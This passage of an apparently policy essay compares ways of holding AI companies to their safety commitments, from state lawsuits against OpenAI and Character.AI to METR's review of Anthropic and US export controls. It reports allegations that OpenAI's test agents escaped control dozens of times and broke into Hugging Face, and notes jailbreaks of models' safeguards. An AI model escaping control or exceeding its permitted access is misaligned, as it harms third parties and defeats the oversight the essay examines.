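The act binds companies whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply and asks them to write a safety framework. Most of the leading developers signed it, but Meta refused. Delay is a more realistic way for a company to avoid enforcement. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, and it still hasn't decided a case about Grok under a different law, which is a reason to doubt that it will use the new powers quickly.

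### Suits by state attorneys general

Older laws against deception apply to AI companies even though those laws don't mention AI. A company that tells customers it monitors for abuse when it doesn't can break a consumer-protection law, even if its usage policy only reserves a right to act.

State officials responded fairly quickly to the Hugging Face attack. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states on 3 August, 13 days after OpenAI's disclosure. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported misconduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026)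 announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then announced it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. The states can't take all the credit, because OpenAI had just publicly lost control of its own models, shortly before a planned sale of shares, and might have slowed down without a letter from them.

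California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company's disclosure. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 allows a fine but not an order to change how a company tests its models, which may be why California turned to older laws.

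The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company also said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

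Some of the allegations have more support than others. Both sides agree that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The state also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the state's account, but OpenAI could easily contradict an invented admission, so the number is probably close to what the company said. It is much less certain whether OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, and its internal messages would be the best evidence.

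California also had an advantage over other states because its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had helped clear OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure in 2025 under a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the agreement included security commitments and a committee to review each model's safety. A government can get firmer promises when a company needs its approval for something else, but it may have that opportunity only once.

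### Florida's case about ChatGPT's safety claims

Florida's suit is more closely related to usage policies. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, names several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman, the chief executive. According to PPC Land (2026), it alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers while it had no working age checks, collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and gave answers that contributed to suicides and mass shootings. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests on an earlier model, GPT-4o, to about a week to launch it a day before a Google announcement.

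These are allegations too, and some will be hard to prove. The state would have to connect particular answers with particular deaths, and a defendant can argue that the user would have acted the same way without a chatbot. The claims about advertising are easier to prove because a court can compare what OpenAI told parents with what the product did. Tests like Common Sense Media's can supply part of the evidence.

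Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, but the total could depend more on how a court counts violations than on that rate. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of its residents under 13 use ChatGPT. The maximum would be $200 million if a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, but the total could be less than OpenAI's legal costs if it counted each misleading advertisement once, regardless of how many people saw it.

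Boone's report suggests that at least eight other states had sued OpenAI over its chatbots by the time California did, though that count may include Florida. According to the Florida Attorney General, prosecutors there are also conducting a criminal investigation, which they opened after reading the chat logs of a man accused of killing two people at Florida State University. So many cases at once make it harder for OpenAI to wait out any single regulator, but they may also produce conflicting demands. Attorneys general who run for office also have a reason to choose the most dramatic cases, so widespread but duller failures may get less attention than they deserve.

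### What private lawsuits changed at Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed a close attachment to one of its chatbots. The company added protections for teenagers over the following months, and other families sued. In October 2025 the company announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats by 25 November.

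Character.AI's ban was a much bigger change than a new filter, and it came 13 months after the first suit. The lawsuits probably helped cause it, but they weren't the only pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, had demanded information from Character.AI and other chatbot companies in September, and the day before the announcement, senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. No court had ordered the company's ban, so it counts as prompted enforcement of a stricter rule.

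A private lawsuit can uncover evidence that a regulator might never look for, because once a judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiff can demand internal messages and question managers under oath. A grieving parent can also sue without convincing a government agency that the case is important. But someone has to suffer a serious injury first and know that the product was involved. Fraud victims, for example, may never learn that the fraudster used a chatbot.

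Companies can avoid most of the disclosure in a lawsuit by settling. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle with several families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. When a company settles, victims get paid sooner and avoid a trial, but the public gets no finding about what the company knew.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that Disney has opened the bidding for a licence to its technology at $20 million. Disney is also hiring many of Character.AI's staff. A buyer in bankruptcy can often acquire assets free of the seller's old debts, so the product may remain in use after the company that people sued over it is gone. Lawsuits also deter a company less as it runs out of money, since it can't pay more than it has. Americans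 for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require safety tests before release. This duty would apply to a new owner as well as the old one.

### METR's access to Anthropic

An outside assessor can look inside a company before anyone is hurt. The best recent example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On 5 November 2026, it published a review of the part of Anthropic's August risk report about AI speeding up AI research. The review concerns Anthropic's safety framework rather than its usage policy, but an assessor with the same kind of access could examine account bans.

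Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked inside Anthropic. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

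Working without a fee avoids one fault of Gujarat's old audits, in which the plant paid the auditor. But Anthropic still chose which assessors to let in, and an assessor that wants to return next year has some reason to soften its criticism.

The access revealed information that the public couldn't have found. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises as progress, observed or expected, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and plausibly because of AI. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and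 added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's promises to delay a model apply only to models beyond it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It had earlier warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR's review may have hastened the decision or merely preceded it.

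### Who controls what the assessor can publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's work, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

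That reason is sensible in this case because a detailed account of how one company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same, which is the danger the review was about. But a company could give the same reason for removing something embarrassing, and readers can't tell the difference. They can check only part of METR's reasoning and have to trust its conclusions for the rest. METR did print a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what was left out.

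An earlier METR review had worse terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But even a veto that a company never uses can distort the record, because the public never sees the reviews that companies do veto. METR's right to disclose redactions is therefore a real improvement.

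METR has no power to make Anthropic act on a finding, but it can review a subject again. When Anthropic planned to revise its February risk report, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and promised another if the final changes affected its opinion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't used it.

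Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's internal risk teams. Several evaluators would be harder for the company to win over than one. The plan would be better still if someone other than Anthropic chose the evaluators and a regulator received the evidence that was redacted, so that it could check whether each redaction was justified. SB 53 requires neither, though it does require a company's framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors. A company that uses none could comply by saying so.

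### Export controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a model off the market almost immediately. It banned foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone.

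The administration said it feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models. Late in June it let Anthropic offer Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and by 1 July both models were available again. Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

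No other mechanism got so much from an AI company in under three weeks. The concern was also legitimate, because a company fails to enforce its usage policy when its model's safeguards fail and the model helps attackers. GAO's investigators bypassed the safeguards of all four platforms they tested that spring.

That also makes the power dangerous. If any determined expert can jailbreak any leading model, the government could cite that risk to ban whichever model it likes least. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, described the weeks of negotiation as ensuring "alignment" with American interests, but another company could hardly test itself against that standard. Anthropic had already fallen out with the same administration over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The export controls may have had nothing to do with that dispute, but outsiders can't rule out a connection, including other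 companies deciding whether to refuse a government request.

Bove points to the continuing risk that the government could turn off Anthropic's models at will. A company facing that risk will try to please officials, whether or not that means enforcing its usage policy. It might, for example, stop banning accounts linked to a friendly agency. The power would be safer if the government had to publish the test a model must pass, give written reasons, lift the ban after a fixed period unless it could justify an extension, and defend the decision before a judge. Even with these requirements, an emergency order could take effect immediately.

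### App stores, payment firms and insurers

Business partners can act as quickly as a government and need less evidence. In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging app Tumblr from its store after child abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. Within weeks Tumblr had banned nearly all adult content, most of it legal, and the app was back in the store. The ban went far beyond the violation because a company that has lost its main route to customers doesn't have time to make careful distinctions.

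App stores are more hesitant to remove larger companies' apps. In January 2026, three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores over the sexualised images, but both apps stayed. X is much bigger and better connected than Tumblr was, and removing it would have cut off millions of people who had done nothing wrong. McRae's study of Gettr and Truth Social suggests that a credible threat of removal can be enough, provided the store sets a clear rule in advance.

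Payment firms put similar pressure on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. In May 2025 the company that processed its card payments decided to drop it because of AI-generated explicit content. That same month Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, citing its payment partners and new laws. Users had been sharing such models for years, and critics had complained about them for nearly as long. A site can replace card payments with cryptocurrency, but it will lose many customers.

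Neither kind of gatekeeper gives users a say. Payment firms want to avoid scandal and legal risk, and they have no particular reason to care whether a site bans too much. A card processor knows who paid and how much, but not what the customer did with the product, so it usually acts on press reports.

Insurers could in principle do better, because they pay when something goes wrong and can charge careless companies more. There seems to be no public case of an insurer making an AI company enforce its usage policy. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business insurance policies. Insurers that exclude these claims have no reason to inspect the risk. If a law required AI companies to carry liability cover, insurers would have to price the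 risk and would want the enforcement figures that companies now keep private.

### Matching the mechanism to the failure

The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. If a model is helping people attack hospitals now, only a government order or a gatekeeper is fast enough. If a company has quietly stopped reviewing reports of abuse, neither the government nor a gatekeeper will notice, and an assessor with access to the review queue would be far more useful. If a company advertises protections that don't work, consumer-protection law fits best, because the state can demand internal records and ask a judge to order a specific change.

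The mechanisms also work better together. Hugging Face's own security staff detected the attack, and state officials then used their legal powers to seek documents that Hugging Face could not have obtained. METR could see Anthropic's private estimate but couldn't make the company act on it. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, but the state has no inspectors inside the company. A law that required outside assessment and sent the unredacted results to the Attorney General would combine an assessor's access with the state's power to fine. The Attorney General's office would also need someone who could understand the results.

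| Mechanism | What it can detect | What it can impose | Speed | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaches visible in published documents or reported by staff | Up to $1 million per violation | No public outcome after ten months in the GPT-5.3-Codex case | Rewrite the framework, word it vaguely or stay under 10^26 operations |
| RAISE Act | Similar breaches, with incident reports due in 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force | Probably much the same as SB 53 |
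| EU AI Act | Internal documents and the model itself | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal of the model | Powers four months old | Delay, or dispute what counts as systemic risk |
| State suits over deception or nuisance | Internal records, through subpoenas | Penalties, repayment of profits and court-ordered changes | Four months to a suit over Hugging Face, probably years to a judgment | Resist subpoenas, settle or make vaguer public claims |
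| Private lawsuits | Internal records, if a judge lets the case proceed | Damages and settlements | 13 months from the first suit to Character.AI's ban on minors' open-ended chats | Settle early or go bankrupt |
| Independent assessment | Almost anything the company agrees to show | Nothing beyond publicity | Eleven weeks at Anthropic | Refuse access, redact evidence or choose a friendlier assessor |
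| Export controls | Whatever the government already knows or suspects | Immediate withdrawal of a model | Days | Hard to evade, but a company may win relief by pleasing officials |
| App stores and payment firms | Mostly what the press or the public reports | Loss of customers or payments | Days to weeks | Use the web, another processor or cryptocurrency, or be too big to remove |
| Insurers | Potentially internal controls, as a condition of cover | Higher premiums or loss of cover | No known case | Go without insurance |
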